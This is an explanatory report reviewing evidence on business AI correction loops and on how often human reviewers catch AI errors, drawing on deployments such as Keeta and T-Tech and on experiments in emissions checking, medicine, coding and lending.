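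Stronger models gained less. For a model with 3 billion weights, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636. For one with 70 billion, it rose only from 0.632 to 0.644, and citation accuracy rose from 0.105 to 0.122. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect on helpfulness at 70 billion as mixed, although both measures improved in the one pair of results they publish at that size. These tests did not measure whether responses were correct. A business that starts with a current leading model should probably expect a smaller benefit than the smallest models showed.

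Human raters preferred the updated assistant's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old assistant's in 33%. Staff also adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. Both results are welcome, but they measure approval and don't establish whether the replies became more accurate.

### Five updates against a concurrent control

Airbnb's results come from a short pilot. Keeta, a food-delivery service that is part of the Chinese company Meituan, published a longer series. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta set out to replace GPT-5.4 in its customer service with a cheaper model of its own, which has 31 billion weights. The team updated the model five times between July and October 2026.

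Most of the corrections came from a leading external AI model, rather than staff. It inspected conversations around the clock, and independent reviews confirmed the failures. The process then separated errors by the model being corrected from faults in its instructions or tools, which engineers repaired. People also approved each release. The results therefore show what carefully checked corrections can do, and a loop that relies on busy reviewers may do worse.

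For each model error, the software cut the conversation at the first wrong decision and prepared a verified repair. A copy of the model then received the diagnosis and the repair. The team trained the working model, which received neither, to match the copy's word probabilities. In the last round, 280 repairs were enough.

The team tested every version on the same 559 simulated cases. In the table, a bad case is a conversation in which inspection confirmed a failure, and a completed case is one that ended with the right steps and the right outcome. The last column compares customers' satisfaction with that of customers GPT-5.4 served in the same period.

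| Version | Bad cases | Completed cases | Satisfaction gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training | 5.59% | 79.0% | – |
| Trained on past conversations | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 |
| After update 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 |
| After update 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 |
| After update 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 |
| After update 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| After update 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 |
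| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.8% | – |

Training on past conversations taught the model to do the job, but bad cases rose slightly, from about 31 to 36, even though the team had screened out conversations with visible defects. The five updates then reduced the number to 11.

Completion hardly improved over the same period, and the final version still completed fewer cases than GPT-5.4. Satisfaction caught up with GPT-5.4's, but the differences between the two in completion and satisfaction are not statistically significant.

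The satisfaction comparison is a strength of this study because both models used the same surrounding software and served customers at the same time, so a change in policy or a busy week affected both. The bad-case figures are weaker. The inspection procedure that found the training failures was also used to score the test, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well it agrees with human annotators. The final version was also the best of four variants the team tried on the same 559 cases, which favours it somewhat.

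Two simpler ways of using the same repairs failed. When the team trained the model to imitate the repaired replies, it called its software tools without stopping, and the team abandoned the run. When the team trained it to prefer the repaired reply over the faulty one, the model passed customers to a human in its first turn. This version completed only 15.1% of cases, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, lower than that of the version the company deployed, so a comparison of bad-case rates alone would have favored it.

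### Less staff time at the same quality

The company T-Tech mainly wanted to save its support staff time. Borovkov and colleagues built its system in three stages, which together take about two weeks for a new procedure.

In the logging stage, the team records what staff see on their screens and what they do, usually for a week, and trains a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the next step. In the second stage, the model suggests steps and staff accept or correct them. To save time, the model carries out harmless steps, such as opening a screen, without asking, and requests approval only before it sends a message or ends a chat.

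For the automation stage, the team trains a second model, the critic, on the record of acceptances and corrections. The critic gives each important step a score between 0 and 1. Software carries out steps that score above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person. At first a person checks the end of every session, and the team removes this check once results are good enough.

The threshold depends on what staff would accept. For example, it might be set so that they would approve nine in ten of the steps that pass. If staff regularly overlook some kind of error, the critic may learn to give high scores to steps that contain it, and the software will then carry out those steps without anyone checking them.

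Three randomised trials compared groups of customers. In each, the treatment group had the automated version.

| Compared with | Customers per group | Days | Staff time per customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working without the assistant | 15,500 | 7 | 227 → 139 seconds | −39% |
| A scripted chatbot, with staff behind it | 77,000 | 32 | 125 → 105 seconds | −16% |
| The same assistant, with a person confirming the end | 17,000 | 7 | 188 → 150 seconds | −20% |

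The paper reports 25% for the last trial, but the times it lists work out to 20%. The assistant handled 45% of sessions from start to finish without human involvement.

Correctness did not change significantly in any of the trials. The evidence for this is better than usual. Trained evaluators from the company's quality department scored 400 chats a day in each group they sampled, without knowing how each chat had been handled. They scored chats from 0 to 100 on the company's ordinary staff assessment form, and they agreed well with one another.

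Borovkov and colleagues do not publish the scores. If the evaluators scored 400 chats a day from each side for a week, and scores varied as much as the team assumed when it planned the sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 points. A one-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed. The evaluators also take off points for a missing greeting or a dry phrase, so more polite replies could offset a few additional serious mistakes in the score.

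By the definition above, T-Tech has shown a saving but not an improvement. A saving may be all a business needs, but the trials do not show how much the corrections contributed, because the first two compare the assistant with something else and the third measures the effect of dropping a check.

An offline test shows more clearly what the corrections added. The team collected corrections for a week and added 40,000 of them to 170,000 logged steps. On steps that staff had previously rejected, the model's agreement with the staff's choice rose from 14.88% to 25.72%, so it still chose differently from staff on about three-quarters of these steps. Agreement on ordinary steps barely changed, from 71.25% to 71.07%.

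Not all of those differences are errors. In more than a third of the 9,370 rejections the team analysed, the rejected suggestion was acceptable, so even a perfect assistant would not score 100% on this test.

This mixture of real mistakes and preferences probably also explains a failed experiment. When the team trained the model to prefer each correction over the step it replaced, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0% with one method and 68.7% with another. Borovkov and colleagues think that many of these pairs taught the model style, and that it learned to favour whichever kind of action appeared most often among the corrections. Keeta's model broke down more severely under one of the same methods. Adding corrected examples to a large store of ordinary work seems safer.

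### Fewer edits and higher acceptance

Evidence on editing comes mainly from medicine, where clinicians spend much of their day answering patients' messages. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a large US hospital. They trained small models on 144,000 of the exchanges and built their tests largely from the rest. The models learned from replies clinicians had written themselves, and nobody corrected a draft. The hospital did not allow the models to draft replies to live messages, so the study did not test a deployed correction loop.

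To estimate editing, software compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, with a prompt that listed eight themes of good replies, such as empathy and questions about symptoms. The team's best fine-tuned small model scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

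That reading is generous, because Gemini's precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so a clinician would have to delete four-fifths of the draft and still write more than half of the reply. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news report on the study, co-author Tim Burdick guesses that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

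A low score also does not mean that a draft is wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best models. Clinicians answer the same message differently. For example, some include advice on what to do if symptoms get worse, while others feel that this burdens the patient. If a loop is designed to reduce editing, much of what it learns will therefore be individual clinicians' preferences.

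Some differences between the drafts and clinicians' replies matter to the patient. In one example from Dartmouth's report, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Fine-tuning on past replies did not teach the models to ask such questions. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts both before and after fine-tuning, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies in the tests. Clinicians had written many of those replies for the study, without time pressure.

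The team's own method did better on this point, raising the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29%. The team added or removed material on each theme in draft replies, then trained the models to prefer the fuller version. But on replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients, the method's overall score was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for plain fine-tuning and 0.10 for the untrained models.

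Dartmouth reported that adapting AI to individual physicians improved accuracy by 33%. In the paper, Seegmiller and colleagues report a 33% gain in drafting scores over unadapted models, using themes that clinicians share to adapt the models. They describe adapting to individuals as future work.

Research on learning from edits often does not examine whether the edits are correct. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) develops ways to train a model on the edits in a company's logs. It assumes that the edits are reasonably good because users want to solve their own problems. Its tests measure how well the model learns the hidden preferences of simulated users, so they cannot show what happens when an edit is wrong.

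Acceptance has the same weakness. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a controlled comparison at Google between the ordinary Gemini model and one fine-tuned for the company's engineering work. Engineers accepted more of the tuned model's code, and the code also did better on survival, a measure of whether it lasts. The survival result is more convincing because it depends on what happens after engineers accept the code. But faulty code can survive for a long time if nobody notices the fault.

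### Reasons for caution

In all of these deployments, the company that built the system also evaluated it. Its team could therefore favor the system through many small choices, such as which measure to put first and when to stop the trial. T-Tech's blind scoring by a separate department limits this problem most, but nobody outside the company can check the conclusion without the scores.

Automatic judges cannot fully replace independent people. The model-based helpfulness scores at Airbnb agreed with experts about 80% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose between two revisions, only one of which had fixed a planted error. The model chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. An automatic judge may therefore be least reliable on the errors for which a business most needs human corrections.

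Short trials are a particular problem when studying correction loops, because an error that becomes more common through repeated updates might not be visible after the first. Two of T-Tech's trials lasted a week. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot was too short to show how annotation changes over time, and they expect that staff could tire of it. Keeta's five updates come closest to a proper test, but they took less than three months.

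Averages can also hide an error that is getting worse. In the final period, Keeta's model was 5.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on customer satisfaction in food-quality complaints and 3.3 points behind in refunds and compensation. The team warns that these groups were small, but a company that looked only at the overall figure would have no reason to examine refunds.

Companies have more reason to publish a loop that worked than one that did not. Nearly all the recorded failures come from side experiments in papers about successful systems, including Keeta's two collapsed models, T-Tech's preference training and Airbnb's loss of citation accuracy. In each case the team had a test that caught the problem and another version to fall back on. Businesses without such tests may have had similar failures without noticing, so the published results probably make loops look more reliable than they are.

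## How often reviewers catch AI errors

T-Tech's staff accepted 91.7% of the chat transfers that its assistant suggested. This is an approval rate, the share of outputs that reviewers let through unchanged, and a business can calculate it from its logs. To calculate the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers corrected, the business has to know which outputs were wrong, including the ones nobody corrected.

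With e for the error rate and c for the catch rate, as before, and f for the share of right outputs that reviewers "correct" by mistake, the approval rate is:

1 − ec − (1 − e)f

Many combinations of e, c and f give the same answer. In this invented example, reviewers at three businesses each check 1,000 outputs and never change a correct one.

| | Business A | Business B | Business C |
|---|---|---|---|
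| Wrong outputs | 11 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Catch rate | 91% | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 1 | 10 | 90 |

A manager looking at approvals would see no difference between Business A, which has a good assistant and attentive reviewers, and Business C, which has a poor assistant and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten. False corrections make approvals still harder to interpret, because all ten corrected outputs could have been right before reviewers changed them.

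Measuring the share of AI errors that reviewers catch requires someone who independently knows the right answers. A business can audit a sample of outputs or plant known errors among them. Researchers mostly use planted errors.

### Checking emissions figures

The best business evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked figures from corporate emissions reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked each claim correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain.) Participants could see the rules for a valid figure on the screen, and experts had already established the right answers.

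No AI was involved. The team wrote the claims by hand and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. It then varied three things at random:

- Some participants who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, and others did not.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth.

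Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those contained a wrong figure. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference.

The type of error made a large one.

| Error in the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Real number from the table, but for the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
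| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

A participant could catch the first two types by comparing the claim with the table. The third required an understanding of the rules.

This difference can affect what a correction loop learns. Suppose an assistant made four kinds of error equally often: invented numbers, wrong years, wrong scopes and broken rules. At these rates, reviewers would catch about 67% of the errors overall. Broken rules would make up a quarter of all errors but about half of those that passed review. Updates based on the approved outputs could then turn that repeated mistake into a consistent wrong rule.

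Participants also rejected correct figures. For a table from BlackBerry's report, only 21% accepted the correct figure, because recognising it required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. The other 79% would have put a false correction into the record. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so catch rates should be reported with the rate of false corrections.

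Having to type the right value led participants to reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. They judged 68% of the seven figures correctly with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared when the team adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The published version (Beck et al., *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) stresses the wrong figures that participants accepted. That emphasis is fair if missed errors do more harm than false corrections, but the extra step did not make participants less accurate overall.

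Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. Attitudes cannot be assigned at random, so scepticism may partly reflect something else, such as a habit of checking things. Two teams with the same assistant and the same task could still have different catch rates. Beck and colleagues worry about AI researchers evaluating automated systems themselves, and the same concern applies to a company whose reviewers are the assistant's keenest supporters.

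Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a right one. Their correct and incorrect judgements also took equally long, so time logs would not have shown which errors they missed.

The experiment is a limited guide to office work. The participants were crowdworkers, most of whom had probably never seen an emissions table, and more than half of the scored figures were wrong. No group read the tables without the AI's claims, so the misses could come from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) or from the difficulty of the task.

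In a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with and without recommendations from a simulated AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people choosing alone showed little bias, but when the recommendations were severely biased, they followed them around 90% of the time. The recommendations therefore introduced a bias that the reviewers mostly would not have shown on their own. However, choosing a candidate takes more judgement than reading a table, and reviewers have no correct answers to check against.

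### Data analysis, software and loans

Reviewers who know the business do not necessarily do better than crowdworkers. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses of a television maker's sales. The participants saw a plain-language account of each analysis, not the code. The conditions favoured careful checking. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate the analysis method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

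The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, which five participants noticed. Omissions were harder to catch. Most participants overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which any marketer knows about. The sample is tiny, and some of the "flaws" were improvements an expert would have liked rather than plain errors. Still, the holiday example suggests that people can fail to apply knowledge they already have when they review a finished answer.

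Reviewers catch AI errors more readily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or contained a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic tests, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the problem, and some misread the evidence they had.

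A log of an agent's work is not enough to ensure that reviewers catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking an agent that operates a computer missed small but impactful errors when they read a detailed list of its steps.

The emissions and coding experiments used planted errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026), which tests software for checking the numbers in AI-written research drafts, gives a catch rate for errors that arose naturally. Two AI models audited a random sample of 300 numbers against the raw data and agreed that 13, or about 4%, were wrong. A human checker then recalculated 122 of the numbers from the raw files, including all 13, and passed six of those 13. The checker therefore caught 54% of the errors, despite checking far more thoroughly than most reviewers of business documents do.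 In three of the six misses, the checker had accepted a written entry in a results file as evidence. The checker may have been right about some of the other three, because the two AI models' judgement was the only standard for what counted as an error. One checker and 13 errors are also too few to support a general rate.

In a lending study, whether reviewers caught errors depended heavily on where the clue was. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with underwriting or loan processing experience. Each received a package of bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms in which AI agents had replaced the real holder's identity. The reviewers did not know this, but they had instructions to look for problems, including doubts about authenticity.

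Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) contained a concern that pointed to a real edit. All 14 involved mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that ended differently in two places. Reviewers reported the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it was inside one file, and in 5 of the 78 where it was visible only by comparing files. They also suspected three other files, but for reasons that were present in the genuine originals too, so counting "suspicious" labels would have overstated the catches.

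Every file in the study was a forgery rather than an assistant's mistake, and without genuine files the study could not measure how often reviewers would have doubted one. The paper carries the name of the company Scam.ai, although some of its authors are independent researchers. The gap between the two kinds of mismatch probably applies to assistants' mistakes too. If an assistant copies last year's account number into this year's payment form, the form will still look tidy, and a reviewer will see the error only by opening the other document.

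### Fields without a catch rate

The 2026 evidence from law, customer service and public benefits does not measure how often reviewers catch AI errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. If anyone checked these filings, they missed the errors. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing, so the catch rate could be high or low. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, covers studies of how often tools err, whether law professors prefer AI answers, and how well AI detects false citations. None of these studies measures how well lawyers detect false citations.

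AI errors also go uncaught in finance. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 26% of surveyed executives said AI errors had reached their board or external audiences. This figure counts only companies that know of at least one such error, and the companies that check least may know of the fewest.

Software researchers have sometimes studied other questions when they could have measured how often reviewers catch errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code and tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed it, but did not score whether the practitioners found the faults.

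At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, each chat that the AI handles has a human supervisor. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the company added software to flag chats at high risk of failure because people could not monitor everything. The overall catch rate then depends on how many failing chats the software flags and how many of those the supervisors rescue. In a hypothetical case where the software flags 70% of failing chats and supervisors rescue 80% of those, the operation catches 56%, plus any that supervisors notice without a flag.

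Where data is missing, planners assume how often reviewers correct AI errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in payments under SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and also tests 60% and 100%. Testing a range is sensible, but 80% is close to the rate the emissions experiment found for the easiest errors. A plan that assumes 80% could fall short if the flagged payments depend on eligibility rules.

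### Patient messages

Medicine has better data than business on what happens when professionals review text written for them. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

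PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians caught, on average, about one-third of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician caught all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. These edited drafts are more troubling for a correction loop because they appear to have been read closely, while an unedited draft might at least arouse suspicion. A system trained on edited replies would treat the remaining error as something a physician had examined and kept.

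The simulation had no group of physicians who wrote replies without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot even without a draft, particularly in a long series of messages about invented patients. The misspelling and the outdated guidance, however, were already in the draft.

### Physicians given wrong advice

A randomised trial tested more directly whether wrong AI advice misleads professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three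 of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the answering physician's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18.3 points lower with partly wrong advice, also after adjustment.

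Two details suggest that each wrong recommendation lowered scores by more than 14 points. If the scores average all six cases, the three with correct advice dilute the effect, and the loss on the other three would be nearer 28 points. The 14-point figure also includes participants who did not consult the AI and so could not be misled by it. Consulting it was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

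However, both groups had advice, so the gap between them combines the harm of wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that right ones would have given, and is not a catch rate. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

The trial also does not show whether the effect is specific to AI, because the researchers never presented the same wrong advice as coming from a person. Physicians might do worse too when given a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion.

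Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports on an experiment that did vary the supposed source of an error. More than 1,300 teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI system had made it. This is evidence that people defer somewhat more to machines, at least in marking. The experiment does not show how much of the 14-point gap this deference explains, and most of the gap may well come from starting with a wrong answer, whatever its source.

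When a business compares an AI assistant with human drafters, it matters whether reviewers miss more errors because the source is an AI. If any bad information would have much the same effect, a manager would miss a similar share of errors in letters drafted by a junior colleague. The difference would be that an assistant can repeat one missed error across thousands of cases and then be trained on all of them in an update.

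### From experiments to invoices, claims and letters

Seeded errors can make the catch rate too high or too low. The most obvious problem is their frequency. Errors appeared in half of the advised cases in the diagnosis trial's affected group and in 22% of the patient-message drafts, compared with about 4% of the numbers in *PaperAnchor*'s sample. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs and then miss the few errors it makes. If so, reviewers using a good assistant every day would catch a smaller share of its errors than these experiments suggest. Participants also know they are being studied, which probably makes them more careful than a clerk with 200 items left to review.

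Other differences, however, may help workplace reviewers catch more errors than study participants did. An accounts clerk knows the suppliers, can open the purchase order and may have to answer for a wrong payment. The crowdworkers and the physicians in the simulation had none of these advantages. Researchers may also plant errors that are more plausible than most natural ones.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but only to a limited extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. According to the review, the system was simulated and 12 of the 40 test suggestions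 were wrong, so the percentages do not transfer directly to practice. Experienced readers may still do better than inexperienced ones in practice, but they may also still miss many errors.

The best evidence that human review can work also comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may resemble the failed software checks that participants readily noticed, because misheard speech often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

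The type of error therefore seems a better basis for comparison than the industry. For example, if an AI misreads digits in 40 of 1,000 invoices and the clerk has the original on the same screen, the closest match is the 82% catch rate from the emissions experiment, and about seven errors would get through. If the clerk has to open a second document, the loan study suggests that many more would.

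Claims decisions more often depend on rules. If reviewers caught errors at the crowdworkers' rate of 31%, they would miss about 28 of 40 claims with a misapplied rule. Trained claims handlers should do better because they apply the same rules every day, but no study here measures how much better. Unlike the emissions participants, they also work with an assistant that gives a fluent reason for its decision.

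Customer letters are most similar to the patient messages. A letter can be polite and accurate in each sentence but still leave out the deadline for an appeal. If reviewers caught about one-third of faulty letters, as the physicians did with faulty messages, roughly 27 of 40 would go out. In some of those, a reviewer would have edited the greeting but missed the error.

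## What makes reviewers more or less watchful

A reviewer who lets a faulty letter through is not always careless, because checking takes time and most outputs are right. Beyond some point, the errors a thorough check would prevent don't justify the time it takes.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose that a full check takes k minutes, that an error that escapes costs L minutes to put right later, and that a share e of outputs is wrong. If the check finds every error, it saves eL minutes per output on average, so it pays when:

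e > k/L

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this rule to one-page briefs on three companies' financial results. Each brief has nine figures that take 3 minutes each to verify, so a full check takes 27 minutes. Lijo counts a wrong figure that reaches the client as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error. Lijo, an independent researcher, chose these times for an experiment on an AI reviewer and did not measure them in a business, so other firms can use the rule but not the percentage.

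Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a fraction c of them, a check saves only ecL minutes and is worthwhile only when e is above k/(cL). At the one-third catch rate for faulty patient messages, the threshold in Lijo's example would rise from 4.5% to 13.5%. It is usually better to make the hardest errors easier to see than to stop looking for them, as the rule taken literally would require. Showing the source document beside the draft, for instance, lowers k and raises c.

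The answer also depends on whether L includes later cases, since an approved error may recur in a correction loop. If each approved error leads to two more like it, L triples to 1,800 minutes, and checking is worthwhile once the error rate reaches 1.5%. A clerk with a queue to clear has little reason to consider those later cases.

Lijo also models a reviewer who decides in advance how many minutes to spend on an output and uses them all, even after finding an error. In this model, the chance that an existing error is still undetected shrinks by the same proportion every minute. Let s be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and R the time it takes to fix. A reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time lost later to escaped errors, checks for V minutes:

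V = s × ln(e/e*), where e* = s/(L − R)

Below an error rate of e*, the reviewer should not check at all. With s = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, e* is about 0.85%, and the formula gives these results:

| Outputs that are wrong | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Outputs still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

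As the assistant's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a sensible reviewer's catch rate falls from 96% to 58%. About 0.8% of outputs still reach customers with errors, because the reviewer responds to the improvement by spending less time checking. That figure would vary slightly under other assumptions about how people search for errors. But a falling catch rate alone doesn't show that staff have become lazy.

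The model assumes reviewers know the error rate. If 20% of outputs are wrong but a reviewer believes only 2% are, they save about 12 minutes of checking per output but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped errors come back. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes. A business that is unsure how good its assistant is should therefore lean towards a higher estimate of its error rate.

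Lijo's AI reviewer behaved much as the model predicts. When its instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and in none when the instructions were accurate. Evidence on people is less direct. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those given GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes on average and were right 60% of the time, while those without it took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or the experiment may have given them too little reason to check. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), another theoretical paper, also treats workers' misjudgement of an AI's ability as a reason a better AI may not improve joint work.

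### Paying people to check

Even when checking is worthwhile for the business, it may not be worthwhile for the reviewer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this conflict gets worse as AI improves. They call it the human–AI contracting paradox.

Their argument assumes that reviewers weigh pay against effort, that the employer cannot observe effort, and that pay depends on the accuracy of the final outputs. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each correct output, and a check finds every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at £2. The check changes the outcome only when the assistant was wrong. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the bonus has to be at least £20 to make checking worthwhile. At 1% it has to be £200, and at 0.1%, £2,000. The employer also pays the bonus on almost every output, since almost every output is correct.

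Yin, Su and Li extend this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). Under a fixed payment per correct output, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort rises at least in proportion to 1/e. They also prove that this cost grows without limit as errors become rarer under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of final outputs, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy. It might grow more slowly under these more complex rules.

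According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm in this position may delay adopting better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable assistant because it keeps people engaged.

How far the paradox applies to ordinary offices is uncertain. Many reviewers earn a salary and check because they take pride in their work or fear blame. The Wharton initiative holds that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes from theory, and a business would have to test it on its own staff. The proof also omits an obvious scheme, paying for each confirmed catch. Because this payment depends on what the assistant got wrong as well as on whether the final output is right, its average cost need not rise out of control. But the payments would become rare and large, and staff would be tempted to "correct" good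 outputs unless someone confirmed each catch.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the assistant's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they fix. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is £40, a check that takes £2 worth of effort is worthwhile however good the assistant is, and the employer pays at most £2 per output on average. The planted errors can be altered outputs or real mistakes from the assistant's past work, and the real mistakes are harder to recognise as tests. The team tried the scheme only on simulated workers. In a correction loop, the business would also have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before they reached a customer or the training data.

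Experiments with real people suggest that bonuses help only under some conditions. In the emissions experiment described earlier, a prize for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that depended partly on the AI's confidence. These bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people had to put in more mental effort and completed fewer tasks. Such bonuses can lead people to rely less on the AI even when it clearly outperforms them.

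Employers can also make checking faster or easier instead of paying more for it. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that anything that does this will improve results. Cachon also values people who know which tasks the AI handles badly. For example, ten errors in 1,000 invoices would be easier to find if the reviewer knew that nearly all of them involved foreign currencies.

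### More output for the same reviewers

A business that buys a better assistant often uses it for more work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that review large numbers of submissions, writes the number of errors that get past reviewers as:

volume × error rate × share of errors missed

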